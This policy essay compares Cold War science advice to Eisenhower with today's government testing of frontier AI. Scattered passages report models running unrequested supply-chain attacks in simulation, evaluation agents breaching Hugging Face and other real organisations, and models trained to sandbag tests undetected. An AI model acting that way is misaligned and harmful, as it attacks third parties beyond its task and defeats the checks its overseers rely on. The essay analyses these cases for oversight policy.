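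The planners also counted only blast damage and left out fire and radiation, so they assigned more weapons than they needed even by their own standards. Kistiakowsky illustrated this with Hiroshima. Rathjens had used an atlas to find a Soviet city that resembled Hiroshima, then checked which weapons the plan assigned to it. He remembered one weapon of four megatons or a little more, about 300 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, and three more of over a megaton each. This is his recollection of a single city, and he did not recall telling the president about it. When McNamara asked the planners how they would treat a target like Hiroshima or Nagasaki, they gave a much lower figure of three 80-kiloton weapons, with a combined yield still about eleven times that of the Nagasaki bomb.

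Senior officers had reached similar conclusions. In *Memorandum From Burke to Flag and General Officers*, Burke wanted targets "really destroyed once instead of several times", and the Army and the Pacific and Atlantic commands made much the same complaint over the following weeks. The review was also not entirely neutral between the services. Rathjens said he already leaned towards the Navy's view that being able to destroy the Soviet Union as a functioning society was enough to deter it.

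Kistiakowsky briefed Eisenhower in late November. The president later told his naval aide that the plan "frighten[ed] the devil out of me". Rathjens, who remembered Eisenhower as visibly upset and critical of Power, expected SAC to have a new commander within a week, but "nothing happened".

Kistiakowsky advised Eisenhower to put SIOP-62 into effect, as the best plan anyone could expect under the circumstances, and to revise the methods for the next one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, accepted the plan in December 1960. Eisenhower sent the report to his defence secretary, Thomas Gates, who passed it to the Joint Chiefs on 20 January 1961, the day Eisenhower left office. The plan took effect on 1 April 1961.

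Power still told the Joint Chiefs in February 1961 that the existing guidance would do for the next plan, according to Strategic Air Command's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964). They issued new guidance in October anyway, and the resulting plan, SIOP-63, had five attack options, two of them meant to spare cities. McNamara had pressed for those options, and it is hard to say how much Kistiakowsky's report contributed to them. But the overkill remained, and Burr (2007), in *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill*, found that planners still required a 90 per cent expectancy of severe damage to nuclear sites and assigned about 80 weapons to greater Moscow. By 1964 the requirement for the most important nuclear targets was 95 per cent, according to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear War Plan Option Sought Destruction of China and Soviet Union* (2018).

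### What the president's letter did

A security clearance permits a person to see secrets but does not oblige anyone to show them. Kistiakowsky had the clearances before he went to Omaha, but Power would have turned him away without Eisenhower's letter, which obliged Power to give him access. Eisenhower could impose that obligation because Power was his subordinate. The letter gave access to someone who did not belong to the Air Force and had nothing to gain from a larger one.

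Another of Rathjens's stories shows what happens without such a letter. He served on a committee that visited SAC when Power was trying to save the B-70 bomber. Only two of its members had clearance for the new satellite photographs, and adding others required approval from Washington. Power cleared the whole committee on his own initiative because he thought the pictures would help his case. He pointed to railway spurs and roads in remote areas and said they would become missile sites. When the members asked how he knew, he answered that he believed it. Seeing the photographs let them judge the evidence for themselves. An agency will often open its files when it thinks they support its case, so an order to grant access matters most when the files don't support it.

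However, the reviewers could not test their conclusions in public. According to SAC's own history, experts disagreed on the scientific question of how much damage fire and fallout would add to blast. University physicists could have worked on it, but they did not know what the war plan assumed, or that there was one. Burr knows of no mention of the SIOP in print before December 1973, by which time PSAC no longer existed. Kistiakowsky gave Eisenhower four reasons for reviewing the planners' methods, and the State Department's published text of his memo still withholds three of them. The evidence for Eisenhower's remark about the devil is a historian's reading of Navy files in the early 1980s. The Navy reclassified those files soon afterwards, and the record of the conversation later went missing.

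Secrecy also reduced checking within the government. In 1961 the Navy ran its own simulation of SIOP-62 with help from civilian organisations. Power complained that this might have compromised the plan. He stopped his own staff's hand-played war games and had the material from them destroyed. The Navy was confident that nothing had leaked, but the Joint Chiefs barred civilian contractors from war games of current plans. A small group with clearances could still find errors, but fewer people could catch the ones it missed.

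### Companies hold the secrets about frontier AI

The company that trained a frontier model holds the most important secrets about it, including the model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine its behaviour), the training methods, the test results, and the records of what the model does inside the company before release. A government security clearance does not give an adviser access to any of this. The president can send an adviser to the military's nuclear command in Omaha with a letter authorising access, but OpenAI and Anthropic are not part of his chain of command.

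Government testers therefore rely on agreements. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, five developers had agreed by May 2026 to give CAISSI (then called CAISI) access to models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had worked with the centre since 2024, renegotiated their terms, and Google, Microsoft and xAI joined them. Tom's Hardware described the five as all the major US laboratories, though Meta was not among them. The centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models.

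Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that developers often give the testers versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. This access is valuable because a tester who has only the public version can't easily tell whether a model that refuses to help with a cyberattack is unable to help or has only learned to decline. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments and bring in evaluators from other agencies through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce. Clearances matter here because the government has its own secret information about weapons and hacking, which its evaluators can use to build tests that a developer's staff could not.

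Testing a model shows what it can do under the conditions the testers set up, but not how its developer trained it, what the developer's own tests found, or what other copies of the model are doing on the developer's computers. Kistiakowsky's most useful findings came from questioning the planners about their procedure. If the Air Force had given him only the finished target list, he could have seen that it was long, but probably not that the staff had redone the computer's work by hand.

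UK AISI also gets its access by agreement. That access let it test a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers (separate filters that block dangerous requests) switched off. The Next Web described the results in September 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. The tests ran entirely in simulation. In 29.2 per cent of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims by tampering with software or services they rely on. Nobody had asked for the attack, and its targets were outside the task's scope. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did the same in 6.3 per cent of runs.

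These figures do not measure how often Astra would do this for ordinary customers, because the filters were off and the victims were simulated. But a government would want to know about the more than fourfold increase from one model to the next, and outsiders could not have measured it on the public version, which refuses advanced cyber requests. The findings came out on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI began rolling out the model, so access to an unreleased model does not guarantee that anyone outside the company and the government learns the results before release.

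### The June 2026 executive order

In the United States, President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), added a second route. Section 3 gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with the government to choose those partners. The section does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

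The order's threshold depends on cyber capabilities alone, so a model that was dangerous in biology but mediocre at hacking might not qualify. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, a draft that Trump declined to sign in May gave the government 90 days of access, and an early version would have made the review mandatory.

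Officials finished the voluntary framework at the start of August and went through it with the companies on 4 August. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it covered only closed-source models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and a "national security risk", and that it did not clearly define either term. This excluded open models, whose weights anyone can download. Outsiders can test an open model once it is released, so the government needs less help to get access to it. But a developer can't take back downloaded weights, so testing before release would be more useful for open models than for closed ones.

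Even the extent of the companies' agreement is uncertain. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting had agreed to the arrangement, but Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) noted that the White House had announced no agreements. The framework would settle some of this, but Axios's *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

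The order makes the benchmark and the threshold secret. It does not make the framework secret, but a White House official told Axios that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). There are good reasons to hide test questions, since a developer could train a model to do well on them, and a detailed list of dangerous hacking skills might help attackers. It is harder to justify hiding the definition of a covered model, because independent researchers can't say whether the threshold is too high if they don't know what it is. PSAC's advisers had the same problem with the SIOP, but they had the authority to demand answers from the people who wrote it.

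### Incidents before release

The agreements and the order both concentrate on the weeks before a release, but some of the worst incidents of 2026 happened earlier, during developers' own testing. From 11 to 13 July, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity evaluation. An agent is a model that carries out a series of actions on a computer with little supervision. A government tester who received the finished model some weeks later would not have seen the break-in.

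Outsiders also learned of such incidents late. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. The earliest case dated back to April, about three months before the disclosure. The Associated Press reported in late September that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites over the summer. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been breached, four days before OpenAI established that its agents were probably responsible.

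These delays have at least two possible causes. A company may know about an incident and not disclose it, in which case a duty to report by a deadline would help. Or it may not have noticed the incident, as seems to have happened at OpenAI in July, and then a duty to report doesn't help until someone looks for incidents. The published dates rarely show how long a company took to find an incident and how long it then took to announce it. The reporting system that Emil Michael is to build for the Super Intelligence Force would address the first cause much better than the second.

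People stationed inside the companies might deal with both. In a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding third-party evaluators in AI companies. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for the others, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. An embedded evaluator could in principle watch a model during training and internal use and ask staff why they had made a decision. That is closer to what Kistiakowsky did in Omaha than any test of a finished model. But the company invites the evaluator, and unless a contract or law provides otherwise, it can also decide which meetings and records the evaluator sees. Power's choice of satellite photographs suggests that it matters who makes that decision.

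In the White House accord of 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump described the accord as "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own safety procedures, which pre-deployment testing can't do. It is less likely to discover that the procedures themselves are badly designed, which was the main fault Kistiakowsky found with the damage criteria.

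### A legal right to inspect

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose AI model to hand over documents and other information. If that does not settle whether the provider is complying with the law, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026.

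On paper this reproduces the two most important features of Eisenhower's letter. The holder of the secrets has to give reviewers access to them, and the reviewers can come from outside both the company and the permanent bureaucracy. It improves on the letter by not depending on one leader's wishes. Kistiakowsky's authority lasted only as long as Eisenhower's presidency, which had about two months left when Kistiakowsky reported.

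The Commission has less power to get access early. Kistiakowsky saw SIOP-62 about a month before the Joint Chiefs approved it, while the planners were still at work. The AI Act's duties centre on models that providers place on the European market. Providers must notify the Commission when a model reaches the threshold for systemic risk, or when they know that it will, so the Commission may hear of a model before its release. It is much less clear how far the Commission could inspect a model that a California company was using only internally, as in several of the 2026 incidents. A developer can also keep a model out of the EU.

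The Commission must also state its legal basis and its reasons when it demands access, and a company can challenge a fine in court. Power could complain about Kistiakowsky, but he couldn't challenge the president's letter in court. These protections slow inspections, but there is a good case for them when the target is a private company, because a government could abuse its access to punish that company. A president who inspects his own air force has little opportunity for that kind of abuse. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that even the voluntary June order could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over the use of its models in autonomous weapons.

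The nearest American equivalent was President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, to make developers report large training runs and safety test results. Critics argued that Congress had not meant the statute for this, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Even under the order, the government relied on what the companies reported. A power closer to Eisenhower's would let inspectors question a developer's staff and read its internal records while a model was still in training. Europe has part of that power, while the United States has so far relied on the companies' consent.

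## Where the technical expertise comes from

Eisenhower's letter got Kistiakowsky into the war planners' briefings in Omaha, but he needed technical expertise to know what to ask. He had run the explosives division at Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, and he knew how much judgement goes into a weapons calculation. An official with the same access but without that background might have accepted the planners' computer results without question.

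### Scientists from the wartime laboratories

Many of PSAC's members had worked in one of two wartime laboratories. The Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed radar from 1940, and Los Alamos developed the atomic bomb from 1943. DuBridge directed the Radiation Laboratory, and Rabi was one of his deputies. Bethe led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, where Hornig helped design the bomb's firing system. Wiesner worked at both. The government funded both laboratories and so trained a generation of scientists in weapons work. Most of them went back to universities after the war.

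Committee members could therefore tell which numbers in a weapons proposal were reliable, and their salaries did not depend on what they concluded. Their independence had limits, because universities took large military contracts and many members consulted for weapons laboratories or defence companies. But consulting also kept their knowledge up to date. Bethe spent much of 1952 at Los Alamos working on the hydrogen bomb, so in 1958 he was not relying only on what he had learned in the war.

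### Two sets of experts on a nuclear test ban

The debate over a nuclear test ban from 1957 to 1959 shows what such people could add and where they could go wrong. Fallout from bomb tests had alarmed the public in many countries. Eisenhower needed to know what the United States would lose by stopping its tests and whether it could catch the Soviet Union cheating.

In 1957 Eisenhower heard about nuclear testing mainly from Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which built the bombs, and from two physicists Strauss trusted, Ernest Lawrence and Edward Teller, who had both helped create the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California. On 24 June Strauss brought them to the White House, where they told Eisenhower that a few more years of testing would produce "clean" bombs with very little fallout. If they were right, a test ban would stop the tests needed to solve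 the fallout problem. Eisenhower had nobody on his own staff who could check the claim. Other physicists, including Rabi, disagreed, but Eisenhower wrote in his diary that October that Rabi's group and the Livermore pair were hardly on speaking terms.

Historians disagree about whether Eisenhower wanted a nuclear test ban. Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, drew on interviews with him and all three science advisers involved, and concluded that he saw little security advantage in a ban for its own sake. Greene (2006), in *Eisenhower, Science Advice, and the Nuclear Test-Ban Debate, 1945-1963*, drew on government archives and private papers, and concluded that he strongly wanted one. If Greene is right, the experts of 1957 were holding Eisenhower back from a ban he already favoured, which made a second opinion more useful to him.

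He got one from the National Security Council Ad Hoc Working Group, better known as the Bethe panel after its chairman. The council ordered the study on 6 January 1958, about six weeks after PSAC moved into the White House. Its members came from PSAC, the Pentagon, the AEC and the CIA, and included Harold Brown, a young physicist from Livermore. All the members agreed with the report, according to the covering letter that Bethe, Brown and Coiner (1958) and their colleagues sent to Killian on 27 March.

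The panel concluded that the United States could detect and identify Soviet and Chinese tests, except for small ones underground, if it had about 70 monitoring stations inside the two countries, inspectors with immediate access to suspicious sites, and occasional flights overhead. Underground tests were hard to identify because they can look like earthquakes. The two countries had about 2,500 earth tremors a year above a strength that is still withheld from the published text. About 45 well-placed seismic stations would be enough to identify 88 per cent of these as earthquakes, leaving about 300 a year that might be bombs.

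The CIA's member thought that fewer stations would be enough, because a government running a series of secret tests has to escape detection every time. For example, if each test had an independent 30 per cent chance of detection, the chance of detecting at least one of five tests would be 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 per cent.

The panel could not agree on whether a ban would leave the United States better or worse off militarily. The U.S. Department of State's *Summary of Print Volume III*, a later guide to the documents, describes the panel as supporting a suspension of tests, which goes further than the panel's own text. PSAC did take a position when it met in Puerto Rico from 8 to 10 April. It concluded that a ban starting soon after that summer's tests would preserve, for several years, an American lead that the country could not otherwise keep.

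Eisenhower now had expert support whether he continued nuclear testing or sought a ban. Jacobson and Stein rank the agencies by their attitude to a ban, with the AEC and PSAC at opposite ends. In August 1958 Eisenhower offered to suspend testing for a year from 31 October while the nuclear powers negotiated.

### How many stations a treaty would need

By then, scientists from East and West had spent the summer in Geneva working out how to police a nuclear test ban. They had very little data on underground explosions. The Americans extrapolated from a single 1.7-kiloton test, called Rainier, to every other size of bomb.

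To tell a bomb from an earthquake, the scientists looked at which way the ground first moved. An explosion pushes outwards on all sides, so every seismic station should record a push first. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slide past each other and some stations record a pull first, so one clear pull rules out a bomb. But the first movement is small, and at a distant station it can disappear in the ground's background trembling, so identifying weaker explosions requires closer stations.

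The number of stations therefore depended on how small a bomb the network had to detect. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 stations. The Western scientists estimated that these would detect and identify 5 per cent of underground explosions of one kiloton, 50 per cent at five kilotons and 90 per cent at 20. Brown and Richard Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the Air Force, calculated that detecting and identifying 90 per cent of one-kiloton explosions would take about 650 stations.

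The two sides settled on a plan that the British scientist William Penney had presented, with about 170 land stations and several ships. Its designers expected it to recognise about 90 per cent of earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion. That would leave 20 to 100 unexplained events of about that strength each year.

The choice of five kilotons was partly political, because it settled how large a secret test Washington would risk missing. James Fisk, the PSAC member who led the Western scientists, tried to find out from Washington whether the risk was acceptable. He got no answer, so the scientists in effect decided for themselves.

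### New data and the big hole

American analysts began to doubt the estimate about three months after the conference ended. In October 1958, just before the suspension began, the United States fired two underground shots that gave good seismic data, Logan at 5 kilotons and Blanca at 19. The data exposed a sampling error in Rainier's magnitude of 4.25, which was based on seven nearby stations that had recorded the shot. Three others at similar distances had recorded nothing, and the analysts had ignored them. For Logan and Blanca, the same seven stations gave readings about 0.2 higher than the average of a wider set of 17, so the analysts cut Rainier's magnitude to 4.06.

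This correction was only half the stated margin of error, and the scientists who first briefed the negotiators thought it unimportant. But weak earthquakes are much more common than strong ones, so a bomb that shakes the ground less could be mistaken for more of them. The first movements from Logan and Blanca were also weaker than expected. The analysts decided that a first movement had to be three times as strong as the background trembling to be readable, while the Geneva experts had assumed that twice as strong was enough.

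These findings raised the expected number of unexplained events from 20–100 a year to 200–1,000. Carl Romney, the Air Force seismologist who led the analysis, told a Senate subcommittee in January 1959 that 700–3,000 was more likely. According to the U.S. Department of State, the network could give 80 to 90 per cent confidence only for explosions of 20 kilotons or more, although the experts had promised that level of confidence for explosions as small as five kilotons.

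Teller believed that no inspection system could stop a determined cheat, and he had asked scientists at Livermore and RAND to look for ways to evade this one. Their early ideas included exploding a bomb inside a porous container like an eggshell. Shortly before PSAC visited Livermore in January 1959, Albert Latter of RAND, Richard's brother, found a more practical method.

A bomb packed tightly into rock crushes the rock around it, which sends out strong seismic waves. In a large enough cavity, the pressure on the walls stays so low that the rock flexes and springs back. Latter and his colleagues calculated that such a cavity could weaken the seismic signal by a factor of about 300. The cavity's volume has to grow in proportion to the bomb's yield, so the method works best for small bombs. Later estimates suggested that a five-kiloton explosion in salt would need a cavity about 85 metres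 across. In 1966 an American test in a salt cavity weakened the signal by a factor of about 70, less than Latter predicted but still a large reduction.

Bethe had presented a paper in Geneva arguing that nobody could muffle an explosion this way. Latter found no error in Bethe's calculations but concluded that they did not apply to a cavity of the right size. Bethe accepted this, although it damaged the case for a treaty he wanted.

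### How wrong the scientists were

Jacobson and Stein suspect that hopes for a more orderly world made the government's scientific advisers too optimistic in 1958. They also note that the Bethe panel had no seismologist and that PSAC had none until 1962. But the panel had been more careful than the Geneva conference. It warned that a bomb's shock might pass into other ground much less well than it had at Rainier, and it asked for more tests to find out. The contents list of the Ad Hoc Working Group (1958) report includes an appendix by Brown and Bethe on detecting and concealing underground tests, while the experts at Geneva spent little time on concealment.

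Jacobson and Stein judge that the technical work at Geneva was probably as good as anyone could do with the knowledge available, and that later experiments rebutted the charge that it was too optimistic. That seems a fair judgment of the seismology, but the experts and their governments let a number based on one explosion become the basis of a treaty. The Soviet negotiators then treated the number as settled and for months refused to discuss the new data. PSAC may have made the opposite mistake when it approved the gloomier estimate, since some members later felt they had acted too hastily.

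The scientists were not neutral between countries either. *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (Barth, 1998) describes how American and Soviet scientists at a later technical conference split along national lines over instruments, theories and the handling of data. Eisenhower's second team gave him more choices within American policy, but it could not give him an estimate that Moscow would accept as impartial.

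Even so, Eisenhower's advisers gave him more options than he had in 1957. John McCone, who had succeeded Strauss, wanted to ban only atmospheric tests, while Eisenhower still hoped for a complete ban. In January 1960 Kistiakowsky suggested banning all tests above a seismic magnitude that the instruments could reliably measure. By March the negotiators were discussing a limit of 4.75. The 1963 treaty left out underground tests altogether.

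Killian's office also made up for its lack of seismologists fairly quickly. On 28 December 1958 he appointed Lloyd Berkner, who ran a consortium of research universities, to lead a 14-member panel on improving the network. Eight of the members were geophysicists. Killian sent the panel's report to the agencies on 17 March 1959.

The research that the panel recommended took much longer to carry out. The Defense Department, which had little enthusiasm for a ban, took charge of it under the name Project Vela, with $10 million for fiscal year 1960. The government made faster progress on learning how to conceal tests than on learning how to detect them, because the AEC was quicker to pay for experiments on muffling explosions. The first of these took place in a Louisiana salt mine in December 1959.

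### The expertise inside AI companies

The people who know most about frontier AI work for its developers, who also control most of the computing power needed to train frontier models. In 1957, the leading weapons experts worked in laboratories that the government paid for. A president who doubted Teller could turn to Bethe, who had learned much of the same physics, also at government expense. The people who build frontier models did not get their training this way, and those who leave a developer are often still bound by confidentiality agreements and still own shares in the company.

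CAISI comes closest to a second team inside the US government. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's. Vela had the same nominal sum in 1960, when a dollar bought roughly ten times as much. If each evaluator costs $300,000 a year including overheads, $10 million pays for 33 people and leaves almost nothing for computing. Most federal salaries are also capped at just under $200,000, and a developer can pay an experienced researcher several times that.

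Even so, OpenAI's Chris Lehane told reporters around the start of June 2026 that the centre could do sophisticated testing, according to Hindustan Times. His praise suggests that a small staff can do useful work, though OpenAI may also have preferred a tester it already knew to a new process run by security agencies.

CAISI has had trouble keeping its leaders. Chris Fall replaced Collin Burns, who had recently been a researcher at Anthropic, in April 2026 and left after three months, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. Fall was an experienced science official who had held posts at the Energy Department and OSTP, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*. He was the third testing chief the administration had lost in about a year, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a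 year*.

Steph Guerra, a biologist who built up NIST's capacity to test models for national-security vulnerabilities, has also left government. She now works on biosecurity at RAND, as she explained in a RAND podcast (2026). The government can still benefit from experts who leave. RAND supplied the cavity calculation in 1959, and an expert outside government may find it easier to contradict officials. But someone in Guerra's position would need a developer's permission to keep working on unreleased models.

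UK AISI has recruited more successfully. Ian Hogarth reported that when he took charge of its predecessor in June 2023, the department employed one full-time frontier AI researcher. By September his team had 50 years of combined experience. The institute hired Jade Leung from OpenAI and Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and became its chief scientist. It advertised salaries of up to about £145,000, and by 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff. The pay probably helped, as did the chance to test models before release, which few employers other than the developers could offer.

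In *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, an AP story in La Nación, Logan Koepke of the non-profit Upturn asks what role government testing plays if the largest companies build or hire their own evaluators. The test ban suggests that government testing could provide evaluators the companies can't dismiss. The AEC could argue with the Bethe panel but had no power to dismiss it, whereas a company can stop using its own evaluators.

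### The nuclear weapons laboratories

The US government does have its own weapons experts, who can tell whether a model's answer about building a nuclear bomb is right. Since 2024 Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency in charge of the Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia laboratories. The agency's experts have tested Anthropic's Claude models in a classified setting for dangerous nuclear knowledge.

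In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it and the agency had built a classifier to separate worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. The agency supplied a list of warning signs, and Anthropic used the list to write artificial conversations for testing, so it did not have to hand over its customers' chats. Anthropic reported 96 per cent accuracy in preliminary tests. Like the seismic network, the classifier has to find a few dangerous events among a very large number of harmless ones, so its false-alarm rate matters more than its overall accuracy.

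The laboratories' work goes beyond nuclear weapons. Los Alamos and OpenAI agreed in 2024 to study how AI models might help people with biological laboratory work. The Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories also joined CAISI's TRAINS Taskforce.

This is probably the part of PSAC's expertise that carries over most easily, because a physicist who knows which details of a weapon's design matter will still know in ten years. But that knowledge does little to show whether an AI agent will break out of a test environment. The laboratories also use the developers' products. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI agreed to put its models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos. The laboratories are therefore better placed to judge a model's answers about plutonium than to give a disinterested opinion of the company that sells the model.

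### Confidence in the tests

Knowledge of how to test AI models goes out of date much faster. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted in the AP story, says testers used to check only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. But an agent can do that and still make a serious mistake along the way, so testers have to examine every step. According to Kapoor, there is no standard way to test how safely agents act in the real world. Testers who were good at marking chatbot answers in 2023 have had to learn a largely different job.

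Broader judgements can go out of date in a day. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the most advanced American models on some coding tasks. Straight Arrow News reported that the release discredited the assumption that China was still far behind.

A test can also fail because the model does not show what it can do. The Geneva experts had mostly asked how well their network would detect an ordinary explosion. Teller's scientists asked how to fool it, and they found a serious weakness within months. UK AISI's researchers staged a similar contest in 2025. One team trained several models, some of which deliberately did badly when tested, and another team tried to identify those models but could not do so reliably. CAISI could run similar contests, and the experience of 1959 suggests having people who doubt the tests try to defeat them.

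### Keeping up with new models

PSAC's experience suggests that part-time advisers can keep up with AI if their main jobs involve current models. The Geneva estimate also went out of date within months, but the Berkner panel finished its work in about 11 weeks. Its geophysicists could work that quickly because they studied earthquakes for a living and did not have to catch up first. A professor who left a developer three years ago and has since used only publicly released models will struggle, however distinguished.

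Even 11 weeks is too long for a 30-day review, but outsiders could check the full-time staff's testing plan in advance and question the results afterwards.

In 1966, Jacobson and Stein argued that a full-time scientist who stays for years in a non-scientific department loses his expertise, and that one who comes for a short time spends much of it settling in and preparing to leave. They proposed a national scientific institute, perhaps an enlarged Bureau of Standards, where scientists could follow their own interests and take brief assignments elsewhere in government. The bureau is now NIST, which houses CAISI, so CAISI already sits roughly where they wanted such an institute. It needs much more money to do the job they had in mind. It may also struggle to keep good researchers while the White House stops it from publishing, since researchers build their careers on published work.

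Secondments can bring in recent knowledge without competing with company salaries. US law lets universities lend staff to federal agencies for up to two years, with a possible extension of two more. Developers' employees know the most about current models, but they would be judging their own employer or its rivals. They could safely help design tests if other people interpreted the results.

Giving universities more computing power is a slower way to build expertise. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer, which opened fully in Bristol in 2025, has 5,448 advanced AI chips, while one cluster belonging to the developer xAI had about 200,000 that year. Academics can't train a frontier model with less than 3 per cent as many chips, but they can study the inner workings of open models, try out new tests on them and train students whose careers don't depend on a developer. Those students could eventually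 do for AI what the veterans of Los Alamos did for PSAC, but they would still need regular access to the newest models, as Bethe had to Los Alamos.

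## Conflicts of interest among advisers

The people who know a technology best usually make their living from it, so a government that wants expert advice has to take some of it from people who stand to gain from that advice. An adviser who owns shares in a missile maker or earns consulting fees from it has a personal stake. A professor with no such income may work for a university that designs the missile's guidance system, in which case the employer has a stake. A physicist with neither tie still belongs to a profession that benefits when the government spends more on physics. PSAC's members had conflicts of all three kinds, and so do the people who advise governments on AI.

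### Consulting fees, employers and research budgets

According to Palladium's *When Elite Physicists Advised Washington* (2022), many academic physicists more than doubled their salaries after Sputnik by doing summer work for the Defense Department. They got this work through defence contractors, so a company might pay a physicist to help with a weapon that a PSAC panel would judge a few months later.

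Bethe, for example, consulted for Avco, which built the re-entry vehicles that keep warheads from burning up as they fall through the atmosphere. The work gave him a financial tie to a missile contractor, but also knowledge he needed to judge whether a defensive missile could hit a falling warhead.

MIT, Killian's university, is the clearest case of an adviser's employer having a stake in the advice. It ran Lincoln Laboratory, which developed air-defence radars and computers for the Air Force, and its Instrumentation Laboratory designed guidance systems for ballistic missiles. Alvin Weinberg, a PSAC member who directed the Oak Ridge nuclear laboratory, wrote in 1962 that it was hard to tell whether MIT was a university with government laboratories attached or the reverse. Killian took leave from MIT's presidency to become science adviser and returned in 1959 to chair its governing board.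 Wiesner and Jerrold Zacharias, two other founding members of PSAC, were MIT professors. James Fisk and William Baker came from Bell Laboratories, which was designing the Nike-Zeus anti-missile system for the Army.

PSAC also gave advice that would benefit scientists in general. In November 1960 a panel under the chemist Glenn Seaborg urged the government to spend more on university research and to help increase the number of first-rate academic centres of science from 15 or 20 to 30 or 40. Another panel, which PSAC set up jointly with the AEC's advisers, supported a two-mile particle accelerator at Stanford. Congress authorised $114 million for it in 1961. Wolfgang Panofsky, who directed the project, joined PSAC at about the same time.

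In his farewell address of January 1961, Eisenhower warned that policy could become the "captive of a scientific-technological elite". York later recalled that when he asked Eisenhower whom he had in mind, Eisenhower named Teller and the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun, not PSAC. Some of Nixon's aides, however, saw PSAC as a lobby for academic science.

### Kennedy's rules of 1962

By early 1962 these ties had become a political problem. The CIA's *Deputies' Meeting, 20 February 1962* (1962) includes clippings from that month's New York Times. An editorial mentioned rumours that some advisers had used their government connections to enrich themselves and their employers. A news report described how contractors hired government advisers as consultants, partly because the advisers knew in advance where research contracts were heading. The law was also unclear. One of the main statutes dated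 from 1864, long before the government made much use of part-time scientists. Many scientists had suggested resigning as advisers because of their other work.

Kennedy answered on 9 February with a memorandum to all agencies, *Preventing Conflicts of Interest on the Part of Advisors and Consultants*. It relaxed the 1864 law for part-timers. Someone who worked for the government less than 40 per cent of the time counted as an employee under that law only on the days he did government work. A member of an advisory board counted as one only on the days the board met. PSAC's regular meetings took about 24 days a year, so the 1864 law would rarely have applied to its members.

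In exchange, advisers had to give their agency a list of every company, research organisation and university they served, and every company in which they had a significant financial interest. The list went to the agency's chief lawyer and did not have to include amounts. An adviser could not give advice with a "direct and predictable effect" on an employer, a client or a company he had invested in, or help evaluate their bids for contracts. He could not trade shares on inside information or use it to help his employer. If a company seemed to want him as a consultant for his inside information, he had to choose between working for the company and advising the government. Kennedy also told agencies to find advisers themselves and to discourage companies from proposing their own employees.

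On 11 April the President's Science Advisory Committee (1962) wrote to its consultants asking for lists of their interests. According to the Times, agencies had not routinely demanded such information. The committee had therefore probably worked for more than four years without a systematic record of its consultants' interests, so the effect of those interests is hard to trace now.

In October 1962 Congress replaced the old statutes with Public Law 87-849, which created the category of special government employee for people who work for the government for no more than 130 days in a year and can keep an outside job. Special government employees could not take part in a particular matter, such as a contract or a grant, if they, their close family or their employer had a financial interest in it. The official who appointed them could waive this rule in writing after finding that the interest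 was too small to affect the employee's integrity. Kennedy gave agencies until 11 March 1963 to send him revised regulations, and he issued his own revised guidance, *Preventing conflicts of interest on part of special Government employees* (1963), on 2 May.

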